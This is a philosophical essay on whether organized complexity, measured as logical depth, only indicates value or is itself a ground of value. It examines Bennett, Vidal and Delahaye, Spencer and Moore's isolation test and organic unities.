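# Complexity as a sign of value and complexity as value in itself

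## Complexity, value and the claim that joins them

In value theory, philosophers ask which things are good and what makes them good. Pleasure, knowledge, beauty and life are familiar answers, and complexity is a less familiar one. Living things, minds and works of culture have a far more complex structure than rocks or gases, and most people also think they are far more worth preserving. Some writers infer that their complexity makes them worth preserving. Others accept the pattern but think that complexity only accompanies whatever makes these things valuable.

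If a road had to go through either a rainforest or a sand dune, most people would spare the forest. Asked why, someone might point to the thousands of species that live off one another there, and to the lack of anything similar in the dune. They might value this web of dependence in itself, or they might value what comes with it, such as animals that can enjoy their lives or suffer, or the rain and medicines that people get from forests. Both views favour the forest, but they differ on the value of complex things that have none of these other features.

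The argument needs a definition of complexity before it can go further, because on the best-known one the dune does surprisingly well.

### Two measures of complexity

Computer scientists define complexity for strings of symbols, usually 0s and 1s. This is less of a restriction than it sounds, since a string can encode anything that has a digital description: a genome, a symphony, the position of every grain in a dune to some chosen precision. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

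K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Switching to a different universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because each universal computer can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length. Roughly, K(x) is the size of x after the best possible compression.

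A string of a million zeros has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no pattern for a program to exploit, so the shortest program for it is roughly the string itself plus an instruction to print it. Most strings are like this. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin flips, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can compute them from a formula.

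Sequences of coin flips therefore have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, but people who call a forest complex don't mean that it is random. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) object in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* that coin-toss strings have very large Kolmogorov complexity but no interesting structure. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett goes further and treats the quantity as a measure of randomness. He points out that organized objects typically contain less information than random strings of the same length. A genome has to build a working organism, which rules out most sequences. The information that remains reflects evolutionary accidents that could as easily have gone another way. The dune has no such requirement to meet, so the exact arrangement of its grains is close to a random list, and a program that reproduced it would have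 to be enormous.

Bennett's alternative, logical depth, measures how long the program runs. Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics* uses a simplified form, in which the logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. The shortest program is the most economical hypothesis about where the string came from, so by Occam's razor its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history. A deep object carries internal evidence of a long computation, or of a physical process that a computer would need a long time to simulate.

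| String | Shortest program | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | A loop that prints "0" | Very low | Low |
| A million coin flips | The string itself, plus "print" | About as high as possible | Low |
| First million digits of pi | A formula, worked out step by step | Low | High, as far as anyone knows |

Pi is the standard illustration of organized complexity, which is structure that takes a long process to build, as opposed to randomness. Vidal and Delahaye list its first million digits among their examples of great depth, next to a piece of music and the sequence of prime numbers. The last cell of the table has to be hedged because Bennett says only that the second million digits may be deep, since nobody has ruled out a short, fast program for them. He does show that deep strings exist, by describing a procedure that searches for a string no fast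 computation is likely to produce, but running it would take more time and memory than any physical machine could have.

Depth also separates the forest from the dune. On Bennett's account, old rocks can contain good evidence of their age, for instance in their isotope ratios, and still be shallow if their history was so uneventful that a computer could simulate it quickly. Much the same is true of a dune, where wind has moved the grains in the same few ways for centuries and left little trace of the order of those movements. The forest is different because its organisms carry a record of their history. Bennett (2012) remarks in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that even one DNA molecule holds evidence of a nontrivial history.

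Two properties of depth matter for its use in ethics. First, depth grows slowly, in that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Second, copies add very little depth. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium dropped into a flask of sterile nutrient solution greatly increases the organized complexity of the contents, but its many descendants, which soon fill the flask, hardly increase it further.

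### Why the shortest program is not enough

Bennett's own definition is more careful than the simplified one because it also considers programs slightly longer than the shortest, which can run much faster. A string's shortest program might run for a century, while another program, five bits longer, prints the same string in a second. Judged by the shortest program alone, the string is extraordinarily deep, but it would be odd to ignore a program almost as short that prints it in a second. The measure would also be fragile, because a small change to the string, or a different choice of universal computer, could make the fast program the shorter of the two and reduce the depth from a century to a second. Bennett includes the slightly longer programs to prevent such jumps.

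His definition accordingly has two parameters. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is itself compressible by at least s bits. Those surplus bits are, in his comparison, ad hoc assumptions that a quicker history would have to make. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) has a plainer version, in which depth is the time needed by a program at most b bits longer than the shortest. The form in Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, is

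depth_b(x) = min{ d : some p produces x within d steps, and |p| ≤ K(p) + b }

so that a program counts only if nobody could shorten it by more than b bits. The parameter b works like a significance level in statistics. With b at 20, the hypothesis that the string arose more quickly is about as likely as twenty tails in a row, or one chance in a million.

The choice of b can change an object's depth enormously. Antunes and colleagues prove that there is a sequence of strings whose depth, at suitable values of b, grows faster than any computable function. Raising each b by one bit makes the depth a computable function of the string's length. This theorem concerns particular strings and does not show that forests or symphonies behave the same way, but it does mean that an object has no single depth until someone fixes b. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity or depth exactly.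 Vidal and Delahaye accept this and hope for workable approximations of depth, like those that already exist for Kolmogorov complexity.

One alternative to depth is effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed. It counts only the information needed to describe an object's regularities, not its random features. Ay and colleagues show that random strings have low effective complexity, just as they have low depth, and that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large depth. The two measures are not equivalent, but their partial agreement is some reason to think they capture a real feature of objects that Kolmogorov complexity misses.

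### Value, indicators and proxies

None of these definitions refers to value, so connecting complexity with value requires a few more terms. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, not for what it brings about or indicates. It has instrumental value if it is valuable as a means. A visit to the dentist has instrumental value, and the freedom from pain that follows plausibly has final value. Many things have both, as a forest could if it supplies a town with water and is also worth having for its own sake.

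The ground of a thing's value is the property that makes it valuable. An indicator is a property that is evidence of something valuable but doesn't make it valuable. For example, a high score on a school test is normally good evidence that a pupil has learned something, but the learning is what parents and teachers care about. If a pupil learned a great deal and the school then lost the test paper, nothing important would be gone.

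Schools nevertheless set targets for scores because they cannot measure learning directly. A score used this way is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once it is optimized. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who changes the grades. The scores go up although nobody has learned more, so they become worse evidence of learning. Parents who trusted the scores earlier were not mistaken, because the scores did track learning until someone started working on them instead of the learning. The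 paper distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking its goal, some of which involve no cheating.

### The two theses

In *Computation and Civilization*, a talk to users of high-performance computers, Bennett (2013) asked whether the theory of computation could supply a standard of value not centred on human beings. He suggested counting whatever is complex, or hard to replace, as valuable, so that a good deed is one that increases the complexity of the universe. The proposal is attractive because it gives value to literature, species, ecosystems and human thought by one standard, and because it explains why destroying the last copy of a good book is worse than destroying one of many. Vidal and Delahaye have since built an ethics on organized complexity as an "intrinsic value", by which they mean a final value.

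Two claims about complexity and value are easy to confuse. The indicator thesis is that high organized complexity gives us reason to expect that something of final value is present. The ground thesis is that complexity itself makes a thing worth having for its own sake. The ambitious version of the ground thesis is that complexity is the only ground of value, and the modest version is that it is one of several.

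The indicator thesis can be true while the ground thesis is false. Suppose that only conscious experience has final value. Every creature known to have experiences is the product of a very long evolution, and is therefore deep. Complexity of this kind would then be an excellent guide to where value is found, even though it would contribute nothing to that value.

Complexity could hardly be a ground of value without also being an indicator of it, because finding complexity would then already be finding something of value. So on either thesis we should expect to find complexity and value together, as we do in forests, minds and libraries. This pattern supports the indicator thesis, but no number of examples can by itself establish the ground thesis.

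Objects that are deep but seem to lack everything else provide more useful evidence. Bennett gives the example of a beer can pull-tab he found on the ground outside his hotel. The tab is deep because it is wildly implausible except as a by-product of biological evolution and a civilization, yet he calls it worthless. This fits easily with the indicator thesis, since the tab is evidence of something valuable, the people who made it, and need not be valuable itself. The case is harder for the ground thesis, but a defender can reply that the loss of any one pull-tab is negligible because there are so many and copies add almost no complexity. That reply does not obviously cover the last pull-tab on Earth.

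Bennett raises the nuclear weapon as a problem for his own proposal, since it is complex but not good. It is a less decisive case. His possible answer is to average over the consequences, because a bomb destroys far more complexity than it contains, as the one dropped on Hiroshima did. The weapon could then have some final value for its intricacy and a much greater instrumental disvalue, and the ground thesis would still hold. This answer can't explain why the pull-tab seems worthless, because the pull-tab harms nobody.

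The choice between the theses matters in practice when people try to produce complexity on purpose. For someone who accepts only the indicator thesis, complexity then becomes a proxy, and Goodhart's law gives reason to worry that it may become a less reliable sign of value, as happens with test scores. Someone who accepts the ground thesis in its ambitious form will answer that there is no further goal from which complexity could diverge.

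## How a property can be related to value without being what is valuable

Complexity could matter a great deal even if it is neither just a sign of value nor the ground of it. Human experience, for instance, depends on a very complex brain. The brain does more than indicate the experience, but few people would say its wiring is what makes a happy afternoon good. A property can be related to value in at least five ways: as an indicator, a cause, an enabling condition, a part of a valuable whole, or a ground.

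### Five relations

An indicator of value is only evidence of it, as a test score is evidence of learning. Complexity would play this role if astronauts found a deep object on Mars and inferred that living things had once made it. Some value theorists call the value a thing has as a sign of something good its signatory value. The term fits because people are right to be glad of such a sign, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to make more of them.

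A property can be related to value by causing something valuable, in which case producing more of the property normally helps. A vaccine causes health, and so does a rainforest when one of its many species yields a medicine. If chemists learned to make the same medicine from coal tar, that reason for valuing the forest's complexity would disappear.

An enabling condition is necessary for a good thing to exist but doesn't produce it by itself. Silence in a concert hall lets the audience hear a string quartet, but they come for the music. A complex brain may enable experience in this way. A patient under general anaesthetic keeps almost all of the brain's anatomical complexity but, as far as anyone can tell, often has no experience, so anatomical complexity seems insufficient for experience even if it is necessary. If complexity only enables experience, a happy afternoon is good because of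 how it feels, whatever sort of brain made the feeling possible.

The standard account of parts and wholes comes from G. E. Moore's *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore thinks that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, whereas the same object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness can't explain the difference on its own, because being conscious of something dull may be worth nothing, so the value belongs to the object and the consciousness of it together.

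Moore distinguishes a part of a good from a means to it by supposing that the laws of nature were different. The good that a means now produces could then exist without the means, and nothing of value would be missing, but the good could not exist without its part because it consists partly of that part. Suppose the value of listening to a Bach fugue lies in following its interwoven voices. No change in the laws of nature would let a listener follow interwoven voices in a piece with only one voice, so the complexity of the music is a part of this good.

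A hedonist holds that only pleasure has final value, so pleasure is the ground of value, the property that makes things good. On this view, an hour in the sun is good because it is pleasant, and anything equally pleasant would be just as good. If complexity is a ground of value, an object as complex as a forest has some of the forest's value even if nothing lives in it.

People easily confuse these relations when they say they value something "for itself". The philosopher C. I. Lewis, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), held that only experiences have intrinsic value, but he distinguished two ways in which objects can be good because of experiences. A paintbrush is useful for making something else that people enjoy. A painting has what Lewis called inherent value, because the experience of the painting itself is good. A hiker who loves a forest for its intricacy, and not for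 its timber, may be describing inherent value. The hiker could still think that the intricacy would be worth nothing if nobody ever experienced it.

### Spencer's theory of growing complexity

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to connect ethics with a general theory of how simple things become complex. In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), he asked what progress is "apart from our interests", leaving aside whether it makes anyone happier. His model was the development of an embryo. A germ begins as a uniform substance, then two of its parts become different, and each part divides into further unlike parts until they form an adult animal or plant with many tissues and organs. Spencer proposed that the same change, from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, occurs in the history of the Earth, living species, governments, trades, languages and the arts.

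In *First Principles*, which he published in 1862 and revised for decades, Spencer noted that greater variety is not enough for evolution. A tumour makes a body more heterogeneous by adding a part unlike all the others. Early decay makes a corpse more heterogeneous because different tissues decompose at different rates, and a rebellion does the same to a country if it reaches only some provinces. Spencer thought these changes were steps towards dissolution and lacked definiteness, meaning clear boundaries between the parts and a settled arrangement of them. An earthquake that flattens half a city, for example, leaves it more varied but less orderly. His finished formula therefore describes evolution as a change from "an indefinite, incoherent homogeneity to a definite, coherent heterogeneity".

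Random strings raise much the same difficulty for Kolmogorov complexity. Spencer's added clause serves roughly the same purpose as Bennett's logical depth, but it is less precise because Spencer gives no way to measure definiteness. He also allows that definiteness can keep increasing after heterogeneity stops increasing. He suspects that the changes that bring old age and death are of this kind, because they make the body rigid and unable to adapt. On his account, then, one of the marks of evolution may keep increasing while the organism declines.

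The theory so far involves no value judgment, but Spencer's vocabulary does. He writes of higher and lower types, and he ranks Europeans above Papuans partly because Europeans' longer legs differ more from their arms. The ranking has no scientific basis, and even an accurate count of bodily differences would not measure anyone's worth.

Spencer makes the link to ethics explicit in *Good and Bad Conduct*, a chapter of his *Data of Ethics*, where he concludes that good conduct is "the relatively more evolved conduct". Conduct evolves, in his sense, as people's actions become better at preserving their own lives, raising their children and helping others to live fully. This standard differs from heterogeneity, so "more evolved" can't always be read as "more complex" in what Spencer or his critics wrote. But the logical gap that Moore found is the same for either phrase.

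### From "more evolved" to "better"

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore examines Spencer's argument that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as people become less warlike and more cooperative. Moore replies that Spencer has tried to prove only that cooperative conduct is more evolved. To conclude that it is better, Spencer needs a further premise, that more evolved conduct is better conduct, and Moore finds no attempt in the argument to support it. He says that the premise may well be true, but that Spencer seems not to notice how much it needs proof.

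Darwin's theory doesn't show that the species that survive are more valuable, because "fittest" means only fittest to survive. Natural selection explains why some organisms survive and others die out, and it would explain equally well how a species we consider far lower than ourselves outlived us on a gradually cooling Earth.

Moore suspects that Spencer was influenced by what Moore calls the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore's main argument against any such identification is the open-question argument. If "good" just meant "highly evolved", then asking whether a highly evolved thing is good would be the same as asking whether a highly evolved thing is highly evolved. But the first question seems to be a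 real one, and someone could just as sensibly ask whether a complex thing is good.

Philosophers still dispute this argument. One objection is that two different concepts can refer to the same property, as "water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance, though chemists had to discover this. But even if the open-question argument succeeds, it doesn't refute the ground thesis, which says that complex things are good because they are complex, not that "good" means "complex". Moore thought the fundamental principles of ethics had to take this form. In the summary that ends *Naturalistic Ethics*, he calls them synthetic propositions, meaning substantive claims about which things have value rather than definitions. Someone who claims that complexity makes things good commits no fallacy, but they need to give a reason for the claim.

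Spencer did have his own reason, but it makes complexity less important. Later in *Good and Bad Conduct*, he argues that anyone who praises conduct that sustains life assumes that life is good only if it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. He compares people who treat such conduct as good in itself to a miser who first wanted money for what it could buy and ended up wanting only the money. Moore therefore takes Spencer's main view to be that pleasure is the sole good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. The more evolved would then be "a criterion, because a concomitant, of the better".

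Moore accepts that this view, an early form of the indicator thesis, involves no fallacy. But he requires its defenders to settle what is good before they can show that evolution accompanies it, because showing that two things go together requires a way of recognizing each without the other. The same holds for complexity. If a naturalist judged forests valuable only because they are complex, the forests would be no evidence that complexity and value coincide, since the naturalist would have counted the same property twice.

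He doubts that the inquiry would be worth the trouble. If several different things are good, researchers would have to match one complicated set of facts against another, and once they knew what is good and how good it is, they would hardly need to study evolution to learn how to get the most of it. This last step seems hasty, because people can know what is good without being able to tell where it is present. A person convinced that only experience has final value still can't directly observe whether an octopus has experiences, and might reasonably take the complexity of its nervous system as evidence that it does. That person must already have established the link between complexity and experience in cases where something other than complexity showed that experience was present, starting most obviously with humans who can report what they feel.

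Moore makes two more points that apply to any claim of this kind. First, evolution might have been progress on the whole even though many particular changes were neutral or for the worse, so a good general correlation doesn't show that each increase is an improvement. Second, evolution produced higher forms because conditions on Earth happened to be suitable. Under other conditions the same natural laws would have produced the reverse, so a link that has held in the past is not itself a law of nature.

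### Tests that hold one thing fixed

Moore also pointed out that Spencer treats a supposed guide to value as valuable in itself. Spencer thinks that conduct is better if it produces more life, provided that life contains a surplus of pleasure. A hundred lives with ten units of pleasure each contain a thousand units in total, while nine hundred lives with one unit each contain nine hundred. If pleasure is the only good, the smaller group is better. But Spencer's view implies that the larger group is better because it contains more life. Anyone who accepts this must think that the quantity of life has value beyond the pleasure in it.

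The same method works for complexity. We hold everything else that might matter fixed, change only the complexity, and ask whether the value changes. Then we hold complexity fixed and change something else.

Moore's own version is the most drastic. His isolation test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, asks whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. This removes the thing's relations to anything else, so its value can't come from what it causes or indicates. One universe might contain only a slab bearing the first trillion digits of pi, and another only an equally large slab bearing a trillion zeros. The first slab is presumably far deeper. Nobody will ever read either slab, and neither is beautiful. The ground thesis implies that the first universe is better, so someone who thinks neither is better has reason to doubt the thesis.

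Considering complexity in isolation can't show whether it contributes to value, because even a part of a valuable whole may be worthless alone. We can settle this with a second test, in which we imagine something good without its complexity but otherwise unchanged, supposing different laws of nature if necessary. In the table, we assume for simplicity that a mere part has no value of its own.

| Role of complexity | Complexity by itself | The good thing after losing its complexity |
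|---|---|---|
| Indicator, cause or enabling condition | No value | As good as before |
| Part of a valuable whole | No value | Less good, or gone |
| Ground | Valuable | Less good, or gone |

Simple contentment is a natural case for the second test. A woman lies in a warm bath, thinking about nothing in particular, and feels entirely at ease. Her experience has little structure, yet it seems good. Her brain is as complex as anyone's, so the case proves little unless we imagine that a far simpler mechanism could produce exactly the same feeling. If the feeling would be worth just as much, the complexity of her brain only enabled it, and the ambitious ground thesis, that complexity is the only ground of value, is false. A defender of that thesis has to say that the feeling would lose most of its worth if the simpler mechanism produced it, even though she could not notice any difference.

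The modest ground thesis, on which complexity is one ground of value among several, is consistent with all of this about the bath. A torture apparatus is a harder case. Suppose two victims suffer exactly the same pain, one from a thumbscrew and the other from a machine with a million delicately fitted parts, no two alike. If complexity has final value, the second scene contains a good that the first lacks, so it should be slightly better overall. Many people would say it is no better, and some would say it is worse. Bennett's answer about the nuclear weapon, which appeals to the complexity the weapon destroys, does not help here because the harm in the two scenes is equal. A defender could insist that the machine does add a little value and that horror at its purpose prevents us from seeing it.

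Two people could lead equally complex lives, of the same length and with equally varied events, intricate thoughts and complicated relationships, while one enjoys her life and the other is miserable throughout. If the happy life is better, something besides complexity makes a difference to value. A defender of the ambitious thesis might reply that the miserable life is worth as much in itself and is merely worse for the person living it. That reply is hard to accept, because it implies that relieving her misery would add nothing of final value if her life remained equally complex.

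The two lives also matter for the indicator thesis, because they are equally complex and so we can't use complexity to tell which is going well. At most, complexity is a sign that somebody is there whose life can go well or badly. An observer who found great complexity on another planet would need further evidence to conclude that what happened there was good.

Spencer used a similar method in *Good and Bad Conduct*. He asked readers to imagine that picking a man's pocket brightened his prospects and filled him with joy, or that nursing the sick always made their pains worse. We would stop condemning theft and praising nurses, he argued, so the goodness or badness of these acts must come from the pleasures and pains they produce. Moore replied that such cases show at most that pleasure is good and pain bad so far as they go, not that nothing else is good. The comparison of two equally complex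 lives has the same limitation, since it shows that experience matters but not whether complexity matters too.

### Organic unities

These comparisons seem to measure what each ingredient contributes, but they can do so only if the contributions add up. Moore denied that they always do. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he argues that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts, and he calls a whole organic when its value differs from that sum. (Robert Nozick later used "organic unity" for something else, the unifying of diverse material within one thing.)

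The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the principle in symbols. If two things have values a and b on their own, and the whole they form has an additional value c as a whole, the total is

a + b + c

Suppose that admiring a beautiful object that one merely imagines is worth 2, that the object is worth 0 when nobody is looking, and that actually seeing and admiring it adds a further 10, for a total of 12. If the object vanishes and the viewer goes on admiring an imaginary one, the value falls from 12 to 2. On Moore's view, the lost 10 belonged to the whole made up of the object and the admiration of it, and the object itself was worth nothing even while it existed. He says that to have value "merely as a part" is to have no value and to be a part of something that has it.

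If a listener enjoys a fugue and a single repeated note equally, and hearing the fugue is still better, then complexity contributes something to the value of hearing it. It doesn't follow that the score has any value when nobody reads or hears it.

Organic unities also allow something to be necessary for value without being the only thing that matters. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick claimed that a world without consciousness, and more specifically without pleasure, would contain nothing of value, and inferred that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Moore answered that even if nothing has value without pleasure, other things might increase the value of a whole that contains it. So someone who finds the lifeless slab of digits worthless can't conclude from this that only experience matters, because complexity might still make a conscious life much better.

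A defender of the modest thesis can grant that the scene with the intricate torture machine is worse and still hold that the machine's complexity is good. On this view, the combination of ingenuity and cruelty has a negative value as a whole, which outweighs the small positive value of the complexity. The reply is consistent, but someone could defend any property this way, so it gives no reason to think that complexity is good.

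### Final value that depends on conditions

The isolation test also rests on Moore's assumption that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things. W. D. Ross agreed, but A. C. Ewing thought that a better theory would let some relations count. The dispute grew in importance once later philosophers separated two ideas that Moore had treated as one. *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), by Christine Korsgaard, distinguishes valuing something as an end from thinking that its value comes from the thing alone. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998), Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A museum might value the pen for its own sake, rather than as something to write with, entirely because of what Lincoln did with it. The isolation test would leave out that history, since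 it imagines a universe containing only the pen.

If final value can be conditional in this way, a thing may fail the isolation test and still have final value in the actual world. Complexity might have final value only where a mind encounters it, or only where it records a real history. Recording a real history is different from having depth, because a string's depth doesn't depend on how the string came about. A forest that came into existence by an astronomical fluke would be exactly as deep as an identical one that had evolved. Anyone who thinks the evolved forest is more valuable for its own sake values its past, and its depth is only good evidence of that past.

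Conditional final value is hard to distinguish from value as a part. In both cases complexity is worthless alone, and a good thing that loses its complexity becomes worse, so both fit the middle row of the table. The philosopher Thomas Hurka showed that the two descriptions can always give the same total, since the additional value c can be assigned either to the whole or to one of the parts. But the two descriptions can call for different attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with deserved punishment, where it seems right to feel both satisfaction that justice is done and sorrow at the pain. That mixture makes sense if the pain is still bad within a better whole, but not if the pain itself has become good. Similarly, an engineer might admire the gearing of the torture machine while being appalled by its use. Her admiration is fitting if the complexity keeps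 a value of its own within a terrible whole, but not if complexity is good only when it serves a decent purpose.

The conditional view protects complexity from the isolation test, but its defender has to say what the condition is and why it matters. If the condition is that someone experiences the complexity, then a universe with deep objects but no minds has no value, and complexity can no longer provide the standard Bennett was looking for, by which a thing is valuable simply because it is complex.

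## The case for organized complexity as a value in itself

Bennett only suggested counting complex things as valuable, but Vidal and Delahaye develop the suggestion into an ethical theory and argue for it. They want a standard that any agent, whether human, machine or extraterrestrial, could apply to any object, so they allow an object to have value without anyone experiencing it. On their view, a symphony is good because of its structure, and a lifeless object with enough structure of the right kind is good for the same reason.

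### The argument

They do not set out their reasoning in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People value living beings, works of art, scientific theories and similar things, and want to keep, multiply and share them.
2. All these things have a rich structure that took a long computation to produce, if we count the interactions that built them as a computation.
3. Logical depth measures how much of this computation an object contains.
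4. If the things people value have a property in common, that property is what makes them valuable.
5. Therefore organized complexity, as measured by logical depth, has final value.

They never state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without something like it.

Much of their support for the third premise comes from the failures of other measures. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the rate at which energy flows through a system, divided by its mass. No energy flows through a painting, so it scores zero. Some ecologists instead add up the solar energy that went into making a thing, which gives an aluminium ingot a high score because it takes so much energy to produce. The philosopher Luciano Floridi bases his information ethics on the principle that we ought to prevent entropy, by which he roughly means the destruction or corruption of information.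 Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that low entropy doesn't guarantee structure and that trivial things can easily have it. Floridi could reply that his notion is looser than the physicist's, but then he needs another way to measure entropy in his sense.

These comparisons may show that depth is the best measure of complexity, but they don't show that complexity is what matters, because they leave out rival grounds of value such as happiness and beauty.

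Vidal and Delahaye also object that ethical systems built on happiness are usually centred on human beings. They say we could not use such a system to decide whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly discovered planet teeming with life. Extraterrestrials could in principle measure depth too, since it is a mathematical quantity, but they could also measure mass, and nobody thinks heavier things are better. A hedonist also doesn't have to care only about humans. If the creatures on the other planet can feel pleasure and pain, the hedonist has as much reason to spare them as to spare us. The two theories clearly disagree only about a planet of bacteria or other life that feels nothing, and many people are unsure what to think about that case.

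### What the three imperatives recover

Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives from the value of organized complexity: to preserve it, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves or augments it. The third has levels, starting with a composer writing a new piece at level zero. Recording the piece so that it doesn't disappear is level one, founding a library to keep such recordings is level two, and helping a government raise taxes for libraries is level three. A library's security system may have little complexity of its own, but it is valuable because of what it protects. The theory therefore allows for instrumental value, and it treats energy and much of the Earth's climate as valuable in this way too.

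The imperatives imply many familiar judgments. Killing a person is bad because it destroys a unique structure built by genes, learning and experience. Burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred. A member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a species with millions left, because most of a common species' complexity survives the death of one animal. Noah followed the imperatives when he saved a breeding pair of each species, because this preserved existing complexity and made more possible.

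The smallpox virus is a harder case. It is the product of a long evolution, the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the only known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The reasoning that protects a rare rhinoceros would seem to protect these stocks too. Yet people who want to keep them usually cite research on vaccines and treatments, not the value of the virus itself. Someone who values complexity for its own sake can answer that smallpox destroyed far more complexity than it contains, or that the stocks are no longer the last copy because scientists have recorded the genome. But the second answer would also largely apply to a rhinoceros whose genome had been recorded.

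To increase complexity, we also have to know how to add it up. Vidal and Delahaye divide the world into components, such as people, countries or galaxies, and list five goals without choosing between them. The "global" goal is to maximize the depth of everything taken together, so two identical books count for hardly more than one. The other four combine the depths of the separate components. If two components have depths of 100 and 10, and we can raise either the first to 150 or the second to 40, the better choice depends on how we combine the depths.

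| Goal: maximize the ... | Raise the first | Raise the second |
|---|---|---|
| Sum ("additive") | 160 | 140 |
| Minimum ("egalitarian") | 10 | 40 |
| Maximum ("elitist") | 150 | 100 |
| Product ("Nashian") | 1,500 | 4,000 |

The additive and elitist goals favour the first component, and the egalitarian and Nashian goals favour the second. The paper replies that every ethics with a measure of value has to make this choice. That is true of happiness, but a hedonist who favours equality can point out that the worst-off person has a complaint. A galaxy with little structure has no complaint, so the reason for helping the poorest component would have to come from concern for whoever lives in it.

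The choice also affects the judgment about last copies. On the global goal, burning one of a hundred copies of a book loses almost nothing, but so does killing one of two people who are exact duplicates. If each book and each person is a separate component, the additive goal protects the duplicate person. But then burning one of a hundred copies subtracts as much as burning the last one, and the theory no longer explains why last copies are special. A defender could use one rule for books and another for people, but would need a reason other than depth, which books and people share.

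### From a shared property to a ground

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the things people prize share much besides depth. Nearly all are alive or were made by something alive, and nearly all interest or benefit somebody. Deep things that people do not value, like Bennett's pull-tab, are a better test.

Corpses are also a problem for the view that organized complexity is valuable in itself. Bennett wanted his definition of complexity to cover objects that no longer do anything, such as a dead body, a book or a fossil. A few minutes after death, a body still has almost all its cells and most of the connections in its brain, so its depth, Bennett's measure of complexity, can hardly have fallen. Yet nearly everything that mattered about the person's life is gone. Decay will later destroy the structure, but a killer who prevented that by freezing the body perfectly would still have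 committed murder. A defender of the view can appeal to the complexity the victim would have gone on to create, but that makes the victim valuable as a means, and it gives little protection to someone too old or ill to create much more.

Read more charitably, the argument is an inference to the best explanation. We care about species, books, theories and people, and a single property, organized complexity, would explain all these concerns more simply than a list of separate values. Simplicity counts in favour of a theory in ethics, as it does in science. How much it counts depends on whether the theory can handle difficult cases without appealing to other values.

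### Difficult cases

Vidal and Delahaye admit that applying their ethics strictly would at first sight give a genius more value than an average person. They reject this because ranking people would create serious social and political difficulties, and because they think equal rights are most compatible with democracy and so with "global social efficiency". If efficiency means producing more complexity, equal rights are only a useful policy and the genius is still worth more. If people are equally valuable, their equal value must come from something other than their complexity.

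They also leave open where an object's history begins, but this may not solve the problem. If a person's history begins at birth, the genius has probably accumulated more structure than the average person, and an adult more than a baby. If it begins with the origin of life, a few decades of learning are likely to be negligible next to billions of years of evolution, so all people would be nearly equal. But a beetle's ancestry is just as long, so the beetle may be nearly equal to them too.

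Their answer about dictatorships does rely on complexity. If a dictatorship and a democracy are equally complex, they prefer the one that will preserve and create more complexity in future. They accept that totalitarian societies would be preferable if they did better at this, but they think democracies are more favourable to diversity, art, science and human flourishing, though they don't argue that flourishing is a kind of complexity. Their answer is consistent, but it makes the wrong of tyranny depend on its results. A woman imprisoned for her opinions would still be wronged even if the regime ran excellent laboratories and orchestras.

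One objection is that this view makes even a murderer good, because he is biologically complex. Vidal and Delahaye reply that the murderer has destroyed complexity and may destroy more, but executing him would destroy his own, so society should try to preserve both. This gives a reason to prefer prison to execution, but it explains less well why the murder was wrong. Suppose one man kills a brilliant physicist and another kills a patient with advanced dementia, whose brain has lost much of its structure. The first has destroyed more complexity, and probably prevented more from arising, but most people would say that both victims had the same right not to be killed.

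They grant that many people would rather read an airport novel than a demanding one by a Nobel laureate, but suggest that the same readers might still save the laureate's novel if they had to destroy the last copy of one of them. That is plausible, but the readers might save it for its insight or beauty. Few would choose to save a book of meaningless digits over the airport novel, even if the digits had taken a computer years to calculate.

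Minimalist art is a difficult case for the view that organized complexity is valuable in itself, because a plain white canvas has little structure. Defenders of the view reply that the canvas's complexity may lie in the new relations it establishes with the world. But if such relations count, the complexity of the canvas alone no longer determines its value, and a sympathetic critic could find hidden complexity in almost anything people already admire.

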